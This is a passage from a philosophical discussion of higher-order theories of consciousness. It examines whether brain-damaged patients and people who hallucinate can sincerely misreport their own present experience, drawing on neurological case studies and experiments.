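Anton's syndrome looks more promising for Wilberg. People with this rare disorder are completely blind, usually because of damage to the occipital lobes on both sides, but do not know it. Seneca described a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind and kept asking her attendant to move her because her rooms were too dark. *Anton syndrome* (Romozzi, Lucioli and colleagues, 2022) describes an 83-year-old man whose stroke had damaged both occipital lobes. He did not make eye contact or react to threatening movements, and tests found deficits in every part of his visual field, but he claimed he could see.

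Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, uses the syndrome as a clear example of when to distrust what patients say about themselves. Nobody suspends judgement about whether these patients can see. This counts against the view of some sceptics that we should suspend judgement whenever a report conflicts with behaviour and brain data, as we should when two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining.

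The patients' reports vary, though. When a doctor asked one man to count fingers, he answered, "I can't attempt to tell how many you have". The doctor reminded him that he had claimed to see well, and he raised his voice and insisted that he could. In Michel and colleagues' account, he did not describe any fingers. He was mistaken about an ability, and he could make that mistake without having a higher-order thought such as "I am seeing three fingers". Similarly, a person may wrongly believe that she can still speak French without seeming to herself to be speaking it.

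Another patient, who was blind, described a comb in front of him as a small exercise book. When his doctor suggested that the image might come from memory, he answered, "I do see that there is an exercise book". His report of present experience was sincere, but a defender of the reply could say that he experienced nothing. He may instead have been vividly imagining an exercise book and mistaking the image for sight. Michel and colleagues think this explains some cases, and cite reviews showing that people can keep visual imagery after damage to early visual cortex. The patient must also have trouble telling images from perceptions, because blind people with Charles Bonnet syndrome have visual hallucinations but know that they are blind.

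If this is right, the patient had an experience and was wrong about where it came from. He probably also had a first-order state, the image, so his would not be an empty case. Michel and colleagues warn that imagery can't explain every patient, since many never describe objects that aren't there. Patients who recover also don't specifically report having hallucinated. For the patients imagery can't explain, Michel and colleagues propose that the damage that caused the blindness also destroyed the ability to form expectations about normal vision, so nothing seems to be missing.

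Surprisingly, that proposal predicts that people should notice a partial loss more easily than a complete one. In several cases, patients did become aware of their blindness only as some vision returned.

Unawareness of visual loss is also much more common than the rarity of Anton's syndrome suggests. Estimates of how many people fail to notice blindness in half the visual field after a stroke range from 19 to 88 per cent, depending partly on how soon doctors test them. In a study of 153 people with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, 56 per cent were unaware of their blind spots, some of which were as large as a hand held at arm's length. These people fail to notice a loss, but we have no reason to suppose that those missing half the visual field report seeing particular things there. Michel and colleagues find no evidence that the brain fills in an entire missing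 half.

One case shows the difference between the two kinds of mistake especially clearly. A man had lost all colour vision without knowing it. When doctors showed him coloured objects, he said that they were all greyish. When the doctors pointed out what this meant, he was astonished and blamed the lighting. They asked whether he had found it hard to eat colourless food, and he said no, because you just know what colour your food is, and spinach is green. As far as anyone can tell, he described his present experience correctly, but he was wrong about his colour vision in general and had apparently not compared what he was seeing with what he used to see.

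This kind of mistake gives Wilberg limited support. It undermines the idea that people know everything important about their own minds, and makes it less surprising that someone could be badly wrong about their own mind. But people can have false beliefs about causes, past choices and abilities and still report their present experience accurately. Of the cases in these studies, the patient with the exercise book comes closest to someone misreporting present experience.

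### Radical confabulation

Lane and Liang use Anton's syndrome against Rosenthal and reach almost the opposite conclusion from Wilberg's. They define *radical confabulation* as a case in which there is good reason to say that a higher-order thought has no target, and strong grounds for saying that the person nevertheless has an experience. They give three kinds of example:

- Some patients with Anton's syndrome have visual hallucinations. One, who was suffering from severe alcohol withdrawal, also believed that his sight had returned well enough for him to describe his surroundings.
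- About half of congenitally deaf people with schizophrenia report hearing voices, which they may describe in terms of loudness, pitch, accent and gender.
- Some people who have lost a hand feel it clenched, with the nails digging painfully into the palm. V. S. Ramachandran had ten patients put their remaining hand in a box with a mirror that made the missing one seem to reappear. Six said they felt the missing hand move, and four were able to unclench it, which relieved the pain.

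Lane and Liang read Rosenthal's best examples as involving two components, a first-order state and a thought about it. When people learn to taste wine, for instance, new concepts let them become conscious of differences that their senses already register. On this reading, the three examples refute the theory, because the person has an experience without the first-order component. Rosenthal could say instead that a thought is enough by itself, but Lane and Liang object that this would add a second explanation just for the difficult cases. That explanation would not predict when such experiences occur and could not be falsified.

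The charge that the addition is ad hoc seems unfair to Rosenthal. He holds that the thought determines what an experience is like in every case, including wine tasting, so he doesn't need a separate explanation for these patients. The complaint about prediction is stronger, because the appearance view gives no reason to expect that schizophrenia makes deaf people hear voices or that wishful thinking does not.

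They also object that in the second and third examples people's beliefs conflict with what they feel. The amputees know that the hand has not come back, and the deaf patients do not believe they can hear. Rosenthal has a good answer to this. The thought his theory requires is "I am feeling my hand open", and someone can have that thought while knowing that she has no hand, just as people who know how a visual illusion works still see it.

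Gennaro or Wilberg could respond to these examples in two ways. The simpler is to deny that a first-order state is missing. First-order states are in the brain, which may still produce them when blindness, deafness or amputation cuts a person off from part of the world or the body. Lane and Liang answer that, according to most clinical neurologists, the damage in Anton's syndrome affects the areas needed for imagery as well as sight. The evidence that Michel and colleagues cite makes Lane and Liang's answer doubtful, at least for damage limited to early visual cortex. Their answer also doesn't apply to the amputees, who have no brain damage that would prevent them from having first-order states of the hand.

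Lane and Liang add that, for Rosenthal, a sensory state counts as mental because of its role in perception, and that a state in a brain cut off from the senses may have no such role. This is a problem for Rosenthal, but Gennaro and Wilberg can define first-order states differently.

Their other option is to accept that the first-order state is missing and deny the experience. Lane and Liang think this puts the burden of proof on whoever rejects the diagnosis. Doctors distinguish hallucinations from confabulation because hallucinations are vivid, seem to come from outside the person, and continue to seem so despite contrary evidence. A diagnosis of hallucination therefore implies an experience, and Lane and Liang say that doctors make it on independent medical grounds.

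But a doctor learns that a hallucination is vivid mainly from what the patient says and does. The diagnosis shows that someone with relevant training believed the patient, which lends her report some weight, but it is not a second source of evidence about her experience. Lane and Liang's examples are also too weak for their argument. Alcohol withdrawal can cause delirium, so the first patient lacks the clear thinking that Lau and Brown rely on. Lane and Liang also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to interpret the deaf patients' signs that translators render as "heard" or "voices". A patient who feels that someone is addressing her might use such a sign even though the experience is nothing like sound.

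### Checking a report against other evidence

Some philosophers doubt that we could ever show a report of experience to be wrong, because nobody else can observe the experience. Mckilliam disagrees, and compares introspection with judging temperature by touch, where an instrument can correct the judgements that first gave us reason to trust it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot or cold. But if two buckets of water feel different to someone, a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and we can find nothing wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that her sense of touch is mistaken.

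Mckilliam's main example is mental imagery. People with *aphantasia* say that they have no visual experience when they try to imagine something. Psychologists long doubted such claims, but recent studies have found physical differences that go with them:

- If one eye sees a red pattern and the other a green one, a person sees the two in alternation. Imagining red beforehand makes most people more likely to see red first, but has almost no such effect in people with aphantasia.
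- Reading frightening stories increases sweating, measured by how well the skin conducts electricity, much less in people with aphantasia than in others. Frightening pictures affect both groups alike.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of what they imagine. In people with aphantasia they don't, although they respond normally to real light.

Suppose a woman says she has vivid images but shows none of these effects. Mckilliam thinks researchers could reasonably conclude, after ruling out faults in the experiments, that she is wrong about her own experience. She would be the example Wilberg needs, someone who sincerely misreports a present experience.

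However, a defender of the appearance view can describe her differently. Mckilliam suggests that the effects come from processing that overlaps with perception, which higher-order theorists would probably count as first-order. If she lacks that processing but still represents herself as having an image of a red apple, her case is an empty one. On the appearance view, she experiences the image, but the effects are missing because they depend on a first-order state she lacks. In most people, first-order states and thoughts about them occur together, so a correlation between reports and bodily effects can't show which of the two an experience depends on.

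Some evidence already suggests that the first effect can occur without conscious imagery. In a 2019 study that Mckilliam discusses, people became more likely to see red first after the prompt "red apple" even when they were trying not to imagine one. Bence Nanay concludes that unconscious imagery produces the effect. If so, the effect's absence is better evidence about a person's first-order processing than about her experience, and would be a poor reason to reject what she says.

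Mckilliam's method could still help if reports made without a first-order state differed in some other way. Researchers could ask the patient with the exercise book what was written on the cover, ask again a minute later, and compare his answers with those of people whose visual cortex is active while they hallucinate. If his answers were vague and kept changing, Wilberg would have some reason to suspect a made-up story, though Lau and Brown could take this as a sign of the unspecific experience that joint determination predicts. If his answers were as detailed and stable as the others, it would be hard to explain why we should believe those people and not him.

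## The argument from corrupted brain processes

In 2022, Kirkeby-Hinrup argued against the no-consciousness reply without relying on any particular patient's report. He had already criticised some of the cases other philosophers offer as examples of misrepresentation, such as Charles Bonnet syndrome. His new argument assumes that consciousness depends on the brain, which nearly everyone in the debate accepts, and relies on the fact that brains often malfunction.

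### How corruption could lead to misrepresentation

The argument has four steps:

1. The brain generates conscious states.
2. Damage and interference can corrupt brain states.
3. If a corrupted brain state helps to cause a conscious state, that conscious state may be a misrepresentation.
4. So it is plausible that people sometimes have conscious experiences of mental states they are not in.

*Corruption* here means anything in the brain that makes it process information differently from a typical brain. Kirkeby-Hinrup leaves out damage that puts a person in a coma, because someone who misrepresents her own state must still be conscious of something.

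He distinguishes corruption in the transfer of information from corruption in its processing. Suppose a company hires a consultant to write a report, and several departments add their own figures and comments before it reaches the board. If some pages go missing between marketing and finance, the information is corrupted in transfer, and the board will act on a faulty report although each department did its job properly. If every page arrives but the finance department uses a bad model to forecast the market, the information is corrupted in processing. In the brain, transfer could be corrupted if the insulation around nerve fibres degrades, or if a researcher disrupts a signal with magnetic pulses.

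Kirkeby-Hinrup accepts that processing the same information along several routes at once could help protect the brain against corrupted processes. But if the routes gave different results, the brain would need some way to choose between them, and damage could corrupt that mechanism too.

In a long note, Kirkeby-Hinrup adapts the argument to two views of the mind. Functionalists think that conscious states are functional states of the brain. Corrupted tissue may not carry out its functions properly, so conscious states may malfunction. Materialists who think that each conscious state is identical to a brain state can reach the conclusion more directly, since corrupting the tissue would corrupt the conscious state.

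However, something can malfunction without misrepresenting anything. A digital kitchen scale with a faulty sensor may show the wrong weight or only an error message. Wilberg and Gennaro can accept that brain damage sometimes makes a higher-order thought false, but they deny that the false thought gives the person the experience it describes. On their view, the result is more like the error message than the wrong weight. This view is compatible with the first two steps of the argument, so Kirkeby-Hinrup needs a reason to think that corruption would sometimes distort an experience in the way the appearance view describes.

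### Functional fragility

Kirkeby-Hinrup's reason is that the no-consciousness reply would otherwise make the brain oddly delicate. He suggests that defenders of the reply could explain the loss of experience by supposing that the processes behind consciousness are *functionally fragile*, meaning that any corruption of them abolishes the conscious state rather than distorting it.

He finds no evidence that the processes underlying consciousness can only break down completely. Much of cognitive neuroscience is about people who are still conscious but whose perception or thinking has changed after brain damage. He concludes that, without empirical support, it is ad hoc to claim that precisely the processes underlying consciousness cannot break down partially.

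Most of the evidence Kirkeby-Hinrup mentions concerns processes that are not necessary for consciousness. For example, someone can lose part of her visual system, which affected what she was conscious of, and still be conscious and perhaps even see to some extent. He infers that at least some necessary processes can probably be corrupted too, because so many of the others can and because all of them depend on the same neural matter.

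This gives his view some support, but we can infer little about how a thing fails from what it is made of. The chips in a kitchen scale and a radio are made of the same material, yet a faulty radio may crackle while a faulty scale shows an error message. We would need to know how the necessary processes work before drawing conclusions about how they fail.

Some brain processes are necessary for a person to be conscious at all. Others may be necessary only for a particular state to be conscious, as a higher-order thought is on higher-order theories. The no-consciousness reply concerns the second kind. On this reply, if a woman's higher-order thought failed to match her visual state of red, she would lose the experience of red, but she could still hear the traffic and feel her chair. So the fact that patients usually remain conscious after brain damage doesn't show that an experience can survive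 a mismatch.

Kirkeby-Hinrup claims only that misrepresentation is plausible, not that he has shown it ever happens or knows how often it would. He also accepts that corruption may sometimes destroy a conscious state, as defenders of the reply say. But he thinks he has shifted the burden of proof onto them.

### Where the fault occurs

Suppose a woman with brain damage looks at a red wall. Whether her case matters to the debate depends on where the damage disrupts the processes that lead from her eyes to her higher-order thought.

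| Location of the fault | Visual state | Higher-order thought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the visual state forms | seeing orange | "I am seeing orange" | the two agree, but she is wrong about the wall |
| between the visual state and the thought | seeing red | "I am seeing orange", or no thought | mismatch, or nonconscious seeing |
| in the process that produces the thought | seeing red, or none | "I am seeing orange", or no thought | mismatch, empty case, or no experience of colour |

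A fault that occurs before the visual state forms has much the same effect as tinted glasses. The woman's thought correctly represents her visual state, which is wrong about the wall. The appearance view and the no-consciousness reply both imply that she experiences orange, so distorted experience after damage to the eye or the optic nerve is no evidence against the reply.

This is a problem for a weaker version of the argument that Kirkeby-Hinrup also describes, in which errors in early visual processing spread to later stages and cause misrepresentation. He rightly points out that the higher-order thought need not be what went wrong, but an early error that affects both states equally makes the woman wrong about the wall, not about her own mind. The error would cause a mismatch only if it affected the two states differently. This could happen if the higher-order thought also drew on some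 other source, such as her expectations about the wall.

A fault between the two states is more relevant. The signal may be too weak to produce a higher-order thought, in which case her seeing is nonconscious on any theory that requires such a thought. Or the signal may produce a false thought. The appearance view and the no-consciousness reply disagree only if a false thought forms, and we can't tell from Kirkeby-Hinrup's argument how often that would happen.

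Researchers might be able to locate a fault by comparing what a patient says she sees with what she can do. If the visual state is wrong, her guesses about the colour should be wrong too. If the visual state is right and the fault comes later, her guesses may still be accurate even though she says she sees a different colour or none.

### Agnosia and acquired colour blindness

Kirkeby-Hinrup's example of corrupted processing is visual agnosia, in which people fail to process a specific feature of what they see. It can result from carbon monoxide poisoning, among other causes. He notes that patients' reports and behaviour both indicate abnormal processing, and that brain scans often confirm it. But we would also expect this agreement if the damage affected the visual state and the higher-order thought represented that state correctly.

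Even if Gennaro is right that agnosia sometimes involves a partial mismatch, the higher-order thought is incomplete rather than false. Agnosia shows that damage can change an experience without ending it, but not that an experience can follow a false higher-order state.

Colour blindness after brain damage, or *cerebral achromatopsia*, usually results from strokes on the underside of the brain, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. According to *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, people with this condition say everything looks grey. They often see brightness normally but have trouble distinguishing hues. *Behavioral deficits and cortical damage loci in cerebral achromatopsia*, a meta-analysis of 92 case reports, found that nearly all the patients had some difficulty telling colours apart. Patients' reports therefore usually match their abilities. In most cases, the simplest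 explanation is that the visual state contains little information about hue and the person represents that state accurately.

Some colour information may survive, though. *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour* mentions patients who can't tell a figure's colour from its background's, yet effortlessly see the figure when the two differ only in colour. They can also see motion that only colour reveals. The visual system might use differences in colour to find edges without representing the colours themselves, so this doesn't have to involve a mismatch either.

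Carota and Calabrese (2013), in *The achromatic 'philosophical zombie', a syndrome of cerebral achromatopsia with color anopsognosia*, describe a more puzzling patient, who had damage on both sides of the back of the brain. Discover's *The Colorful Case of the Philosophical Zombie* reports that the 48-year-old man described his vision as entirely colourless but otherwise normal. Yet when he saw hundreds of circles in 12 basic colours, he named most of the colours correctly, compared with the roughly 9 per cent expected from random guessing. He also rated his confidence in each answer, and Carota and Calabrese found that it was higher when his answers were more accurate.

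If this man still had visual states of colour, the fault probably came after them. His higher-order thoughts might have been true but incomplete, representing shapes and brightness but not hue. Wilberg and Gennaro could then say that his experience was like looking at a black-and-white photograph. Or he might have represented himself as seeing grey when his visual state was of red. He would then have experienced grey on the appearance view, but neither grey nor red on the no-consciousness reply. The no-consciousness reply's prediction fits his description less well, but his answers are compatible with either incomplete or false higher-order thoughts.

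His confidence ratings make the case harder to interpret. They may reflect a dim awareness of the colours that he would not have called seeing. Or he may have based them on how easily a colour word came to mind, which would not require any experience of colour.

Other patients don't realise that their colour vision has changed. *Anosognosia for cerebral achromatopsia* describes a man who was initially unaware of his loss, although recordings of his eye movements showed he was severely impaired at using colour in everyday tasks. Over two months, his colour vision improved and he became more aware of the problem. If he at first represented himself as seeing colours that his visual system no longer registered, this was a mismatch. But he may only have had a false belief about his colour vision in general, like the man who didn't know he was colour-blind but told doctors that everything in front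 of him looked greyish.

Losing a first-order state doesn't usually lead people to claim that they still have it. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* points out that most people blinded by damage to visual cortex know that they are blind. So damage to both occipital lobes is not enough to produce Anton's syndrome. Something must also go wrong in how patients represent their current visual states or in what they believe about their abilities. This suggests that people's awareness of their visual states normally changes when those states do, and that even severe damage to the visual system rarely causes a mismatch by itself.

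### Failing only when the two states disagree

The no-consciousness reply does not require functional fragility in Kirkeby-Hinrup's sense, on which *any* corruption abolishes the conscious state. A defender of the reply needs to say only that an experience does not occur when corruption makes the higher-order state misrepresent the first-order state or leaves no first-order state for it to represent. If damage makes a visual state faint or blurred and the higher-order thought represents it correctly, the person can have a faint or blurred experience.

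This is closer to what Wilberg and Gennaro say. Wilberg allows an experience to survive in the respects the thought represents correctly, and Gennaro's conditions allow partial matches. Most of the distorted experiences that neuroscientists have found after brain damage are therefore compatible with the reply, unless there is evidence that the two states did not match. Kirkeby-Hinrup is right to call complete fragility ad hoc, but the objection is weaker against the versions philosophers have defended.

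Those versions still have to explain why a disagreement would stop an experience. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that Gennaro's feedback loops might keep the higher-order state inactive when its target is missing or badly mismatched. The brain would then work like a kitchen scale with two sensors that displays a weight only when their readings agree. It fails completely when the readings differ, but still displays a slightly wrong weight when both sensors have the same small fault. If the brain contained such a check, the defender could predict complete failure in some cases without treating all conscious processes as fragile.

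But damage could corrupt the check too, as Kirkeby-Hinrup says of any mechanism that chooses between conflicting signals. If a damaged feedback loop sent no signal, the higher-order state would stay inactive and no experience would follow. If the loop signalled agreement when there was none, however, a false higher-order thought could form. The first fault may be more common, but Kirkeby-Hinrup needs only occasional exceptions. In those cases, someone who defends the reply on causal grounds alone would have no reason left to deny that the person had the experience. Wilberg and Gennaro could still deny it, but only by relying on their other arguments.

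Feedback is also only a possible explanation so far. Many areas of the brain send signals back to earlier ones, but this alone doesn't show that they compare what the two levels represent.

### Gradual and abrupt loss of awareness

If the processes behind consciousness were completely fragile, small disturbances should make experiences disappear without first making them fainter or less detailed. Researchers have looked for gradual and abrupt changes in awareness, mostly by showing weak or brief stimuli to healthy people.

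According to the global neuronal workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the activity representing it suddenly spreads widely through the brain. When a stimulus is just strong enough to notice, people should sometimes see it fully and sometimes not at all. The evidence is mixed. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated how visible a target was. When two targets appeared in rapid succession, the ratings formed two separate groups, as the theory predicts. When masking alone made a target hard to see, the ratings formed a single group that shifted steadily as the target stayed visible for longer. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* lists several studies that support each result.

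The difference may depend on what people are judging. On the *levels of processing* hypothesis, awareness of simple features such as colour develops gradually, while awareness of meaning is all or nothing. *Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* supports this with an experiment on coloured numbers, in which accuracy and reported awareness both changed more gradually when participants judged a number's colour than when they judged its size. Awareness of sounds may also be gradual. In *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity*, a model with a fixed threshold for awareness fitted the data on faint tones poorly.

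The way people divide their attention also matters. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, showed people photographs for a tenth of a second and asked whether each scene was indoors or outdoors. At the same time, the participants had to find a letter among either identical or varied letters. They then rated how clearly they had seen the scene on a four-point scale. For each person, the researchers fitted the average rating to the curve

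f(x) = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^((c − x)/d)),

where x is the contrast of the photograph, a and b are the lowest and highest values of the curve, and c is the contrast at which the rating is halfway between them. The larger d is, the more gradual the change. On average, d was 0.018 with the easy letter task and 0.029 with the hard one. With these values, the middle three quarters of the rise takes place over about 7 percentage points of contrast in the easy task and about 11 in the hard one. A second experiment, which added visual noise to the photographs, also found a more gradual change with the hard task.

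Kumar and Srinivasan acknowledge that a smooth curve doesn't prove that awareness is gradual. Average ratings could change smoothly even if people saw each photograph either fully or not at all, provided the contrast they needed varied from moment to moment. The individual ratings are more informative. In the second experiment, people gave the two middle ratings most often at intermediate levels of noise, which would be surprising if they only ever saw a scene clearly or not at all. This isn't conclusive either, because *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that someone who reports a brief glimpse may be only partly aware of an image or fully aware of an unclear image, and that current methods can't distinguish these possibilities.

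Experience can also be degraded after brain damage. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who could not see in the upper right part of her visual field after a haemorrhage. They showed her triangles, circles and squares there and asked her to name each shape and say whether she had seen it. She said she had not seen 26 of the 33 shapes, but named 12 of those 26 correctly, which looked like blindsight. In another experiment, she rated her experience on a four-point scale, from not seen to a clear image. Her answers were more accurate when she reported a clearer experience, as they were in the intact part of her visual field. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision, and had said "seen" in the earlier experiment only when the image was clear.

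This evidence is limited because there were so few trials. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* also points out that the shapes appeared in 11 places and for three different lengths of time. GR might have given higher ratings, and better answers, mainly when shapes appeared for longer in places where her vision was less damaged. Still, other evidence suggests that damage often leaves some experience. *The nature of blindsight* argues that damage causing blindness in half the visual field usually changes the patient's visual experience without eliminating it. Colour vision can also be partly lost. According to *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield*, some patients can still tell the main hues apart but not fine shades of colour.

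All this makes it unlikely that every disturbance of the processes behind conscious vision abolishes the experience. But it does little to weaken the narrower form of the reply. A faint stimulus probably produces a faint visual state, and damage to visual cortex probably produces an impoverished one. If the higher-order thought represents that state accurately, Wilberg and Gennaro can expect a faint or impoverished experience, just as Rosenthal can. Evidence that awareness sometimes fails abruptly wouldn't help them much either, because the workspace theory explains such failures without appealing to a mismatch.

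A better test would disturb the higher-order process without changing the visual state. Studies of damage to prefrontal cortex come closest to this, if higher-order states depend on that area. Suppose that after such damage a woman kept saying that a red wall looked orange, although her visual cortex still represented red and she could still match the wall to a red sample. A defender of the reply would have to explain why we should not believe her. If she instead stopped reporting any colour, that would fit a feedback mechanism that blocks mismatches.

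## Hallucinations and false percepts without matching sensory activity

The best evidence for an empty case would be a person who reports a detailed experience after losing the part of the brain that should produce the first-order state. Lau, Rosenthal and Brown think that a few patients with damage to *primary visual cortex*, or V1, come close to this. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in V1, at the back of the brain, and then pass to the surrounding *extrastriate* areas, some of which specialise in colour, motion or faces. The patients are blind in all or part of the visual field, yet they report seeing things there. Healthy volunteers in experiments also sometimes report patterns or tones that nobody has presented. If their sensory cortex represented what they reported, they may have described their own mental states correctly, even though the stimulus was absent.

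### Charles Bonnet syndrome

In 1760, the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate. After cataract surgery, Lullin had begun to see men, women, birds and buildings of various sizes. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, he was fully alert and knew the visions were not real. Charles Bonnet syndrome now means visual hallucinations in people who have lost some or all of their sight, when neither dementia nor psychiatric illness explains them. The hallucinations range from flashes and coloured patterns to detailed faces and moving scenes. *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome* gives a prevalence estimate of around 20 per cent among people with moderate to severe visual impairment.

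The usual explanation is *deafferentation*, the loss of incoming signals. When the eyes send fewer signals to the visual cortex, the cortex becomes overactive and generates images by itself. If this is right, a woman with damaged retinas who hallucinates a face has a first-order state of seeing a face. Ordinary cases of the syndrome are therefore not empty cases, and Rosenthal, Wilberg and Gennaro can all agree that she experiences a face.

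Brain imaging supports this explanation. *Vivid Visual Hallucinations in Visually Impaired* (2020) reports that hallucinations were associated with spontaneous activity in the ventral occipital lobe, on the underside of the visual cortex. Dominic ffytche and colleagues had found in *The anatomy of conscious vision* (1998) that the active areas matched what patients described. Colour hallucinations were associated with activity in an area that responds to colour, and face hallucinations with activity in one that responds to faces.

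Avital Hahamy and colleagues (2021), in *How do the blind 'see'?*, asked five patients in a scanner to describe their hallucinations. They then made films imitating the hallucinations and showed them to sighted people. Much of the visual system was active in both groups, but in the patients, activity in early visual cortex built up slowly before each hallucination began. This timing suggests that the visual activity helped cause the hallucinations, rather than just resulting from the patients' thinking that they saw something.

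In these patients, however, the visual cortex had lost its input but was largely intact. Lau and Rosenthal's argument is about patients with damage to the visual cortex itself.

### Hallucinations after damage to V1

Lau and Rosenthal (2011), in *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, first considered hallucinations in schizophrenia and in people taking dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease. Both might involve the prefrontal cortex. But Lau and Rosenthal could not rule out that signals sent back from there to sensory areas were the real cause of the experience. They thought that rare cases of Charles Bonnet syndrome after damage to V1 were "perhaps more decisive", because the sensory area itself was damaged. They cited two case reports, and Lau and Brown later added a third:

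- Duggal and Pierri (2002), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, describe an elderly patient with a lesion in the occipital lobe. They attribute the hallucinations to an interplay of the lesion, blindness caused by damage to the cortex, and epileptiform activity, which is abnormal firing of the kind seen in epilepsy.
- Ashwin and Tsaloumas (2007), in *Complex visual hallucinations (Charles Bonnet syndrome) in the hemianopic visual field*, report complex hallucinations after a stroke in the occipital lobe. The hallucinations appeared in the half of the visual field that the stroke had made blind.
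- Contardi, Rubboli and colleagues (2007), in *Charles Bonnet syndrome in hemianopia, following antero-mesial temporal lobectomy for drug-resistant epilepsy*, report hallucinations in a patient who was blind in half the visual field after surgery on the temporal lobe.

The third case fits the argument least well. The operation removes tissue from the front and inner side of the temporal lobe, some distance from V1. It can cause blindness by cutting the fibres that carry signals to V1, leaving V1 intact but without input. If that happened here, the case is closer to ordinary Charles Bonnet syndrome.

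The first case also involved epileptiform activity, and abnormal firing in the remaining visual cortex could have produced images without higher-order processes contributing.

*Charles Bonnet Syndrome as Sequelae of Occipital Lobe Infarct With Hemorrhagic Conversion* (Sy and Gochioco, 2023) describes a similar case in a man who lost the right half of his visual field after a stroke in the left occipital lobe. He then saw the outline of a moving person on his blind side and knew it was not real. A scan showed that the damaged tissue had begun to bleed.

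Lau and Brown's argument from these cases depends on a theory about V1. According to Victor Lamme, a visual experience requires later visual areas to send signals back to V1. For example, information about motion travels from V1 to a motion area called MT or V5, and a person sees the motion consciously only when activity returns to V1. Lau and Brown adopt this as their main assumption about where first-order states are, because Block has favoured it. The argument is then:

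1. First-order visual states depend on feedback to V1.
2. These patients have lost V1, at least for the part of the visual field where they hallucinate.
3. They have vivid visual experiences there.
4. So they have visual experiences without the matching first-order states.

Lau and Brown defend the third step by pointing to the patients' clear thinking and sincere reports. If we accept that step, the appearance view can readily explain the hallucinations, because the patients' higher-order states represent them as seeing people and objects.

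### What the surviving visual areas could contribute

The first step is the weakest. Lau and Rosenthal acknowledge that the damage spared part of the visual cortex, and Lau and Brown say the same of all three cases. If the surviving areas represented the hallucinated people and objects, the patients did have first-order states.

There is some evidence for this possibility. Paradowski, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2013), in *Three Cases with Visual Hallucinations following Combined Ocular and Occipital Damage*, note that stimulating V1 causes simple hallucinations such as flashes, while stimulating the neighbouring visual areas causes complex ones. So if the surviving areas were overactive after damage to V1, we should expect patients to hallucinate people and objects, as they do.

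Simpler hallucinations can also occur after such damage. *Hallucinations following occipital lobe damage* (1994) describes a man who continuously saw lines, corners and patterns on his left side after a stroke in the right occipital cortex. He performed normally on standard tests of visual perception, so a large part of his visual system must still have been working. The paper attributes his hallucinations to abnormal activation of visual representations, which count as first-order states in this debate.

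Lau and Brown think first-order states are better located in extrastriate cortex than in feedback to V1. They also find it plausible that extrastriate areas could represent the faces, objects and shapes that these patients see. Their definition of early sensory areas includes several extrastriate areas and a face area in the temporal lobe. So on their preferred account, the patients in the rare cases probably do have first-order states representing what they see.

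Lau and Brown's argument is better understood as a challenge to Block. He can say that the patients have no experience, which Lau and Brown find outlandish, or he can give up the idea that experience requires feedback to V1. If he gives that up, they ask what makes extrastriate activity conscious, since similar activity can occur unconsciously. This is a fair question for Block, who thinks first-order activity of the right biological kind is enough for experience. But Gennaro and Wilberg can answer that a suitable higher-order thought makes it conscious. Neither has to hold that first-order states depend on V1, so the rare cases are weak evidence against the no-consciousness reply.

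Kirkeby-Hinrup (2014), in *Why the rare Charles Bonnet cases are not evidence of misrepresentation*, claims that the argument from these cases relies on a hidden premise and, once this is recognized, can't support the kind of misrepresentation that higher-order theorists posit. One premise it certainly needs is that no surviving area represented what the patient saw, and damage to V1 alone doesn't establish that.

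A better candidate would be a patient who had lost the brain areas that represent what she hallucinated. Suppose a woman had lost the colour areas on both sides of her brain and could no longer distinguish or imagine colours, but hallucinated a bright red coat. It would be much harder to say where her first-order state of red might be. None of the three cases that Lau and Brown cite is known to be like this.

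Defenders of joint determination could still say that the surviving areas represent less than the patients report, which would make these cases partly empty. To test this, researchers would need to know how much detail the hallucinations really contain. Lau and Brown admit that it is hard to find out whether the hallucinations are just like normal seeing. A patient could draw what she saw, or choose between similar pictures of it, but researchers would have no original to compare her answers with.

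### Flashes in a blind field

A magnetic pulse to the visual cortex can make a person see a brief flash of light, called a *phosphene*. Researchers can choose where and when to apply the pulse, so phosphenes are easier to study than hallucinations that come and go. If the primary visual cortex (V1) were necessary for visual experience, stimulation should not produce phosphenes in a part of the visual field whose corresponding area of V1 is missing.

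Silvanto, Cowey and colleagues tested this in *Making the blindsighted see* (2007) with GY, a man with blindsight who had lost V1 on the left side of his brain. Stimulating the motion area on the damaged side had previously failed to produce phosphenes in his blind field. When the researchers stimulated the motion areas on both sides together, he saw phosphenes there. Lau and Brown mention the study in a note as further evidence that people can have visual experiences without V1.

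The experiment supports that conclusion, though GY still had V1 on the other side, which may have contributed. But it does not provide an empty case, because the pulses probably produced a first-order state of a moving flash in GY. They activated motion areas, which Lau and Brown count as sensory areas.

Mazzi, Mancini and Savazzi came closer to an empty case in *Can IPS reach visual awareness without V1?* (2014). They stimulated the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, in healthy people and in patients who were blind in half the visual field after damage to V1. Both groups reported phosphenes. Lau and Brown usually class the areas around this groove as higher-order, so one could say that the stimulation produced a higher-order state without a visual one.

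There are at least two other explanations. Activity can spread from the parietal lobe to surviving visual areas within a fraction of a second. The parietal lobe also contains its own maps of the visual field, and activity in such a map might represent a flash at a certain place. That activity would be about the world, and so would be a first-order state even outside the visual cortex. Phosphenes are also very simple, and a brief colourless flash may differ little from the bare sense of seeing something that joint determination allows without a target.

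### Confident false alarms

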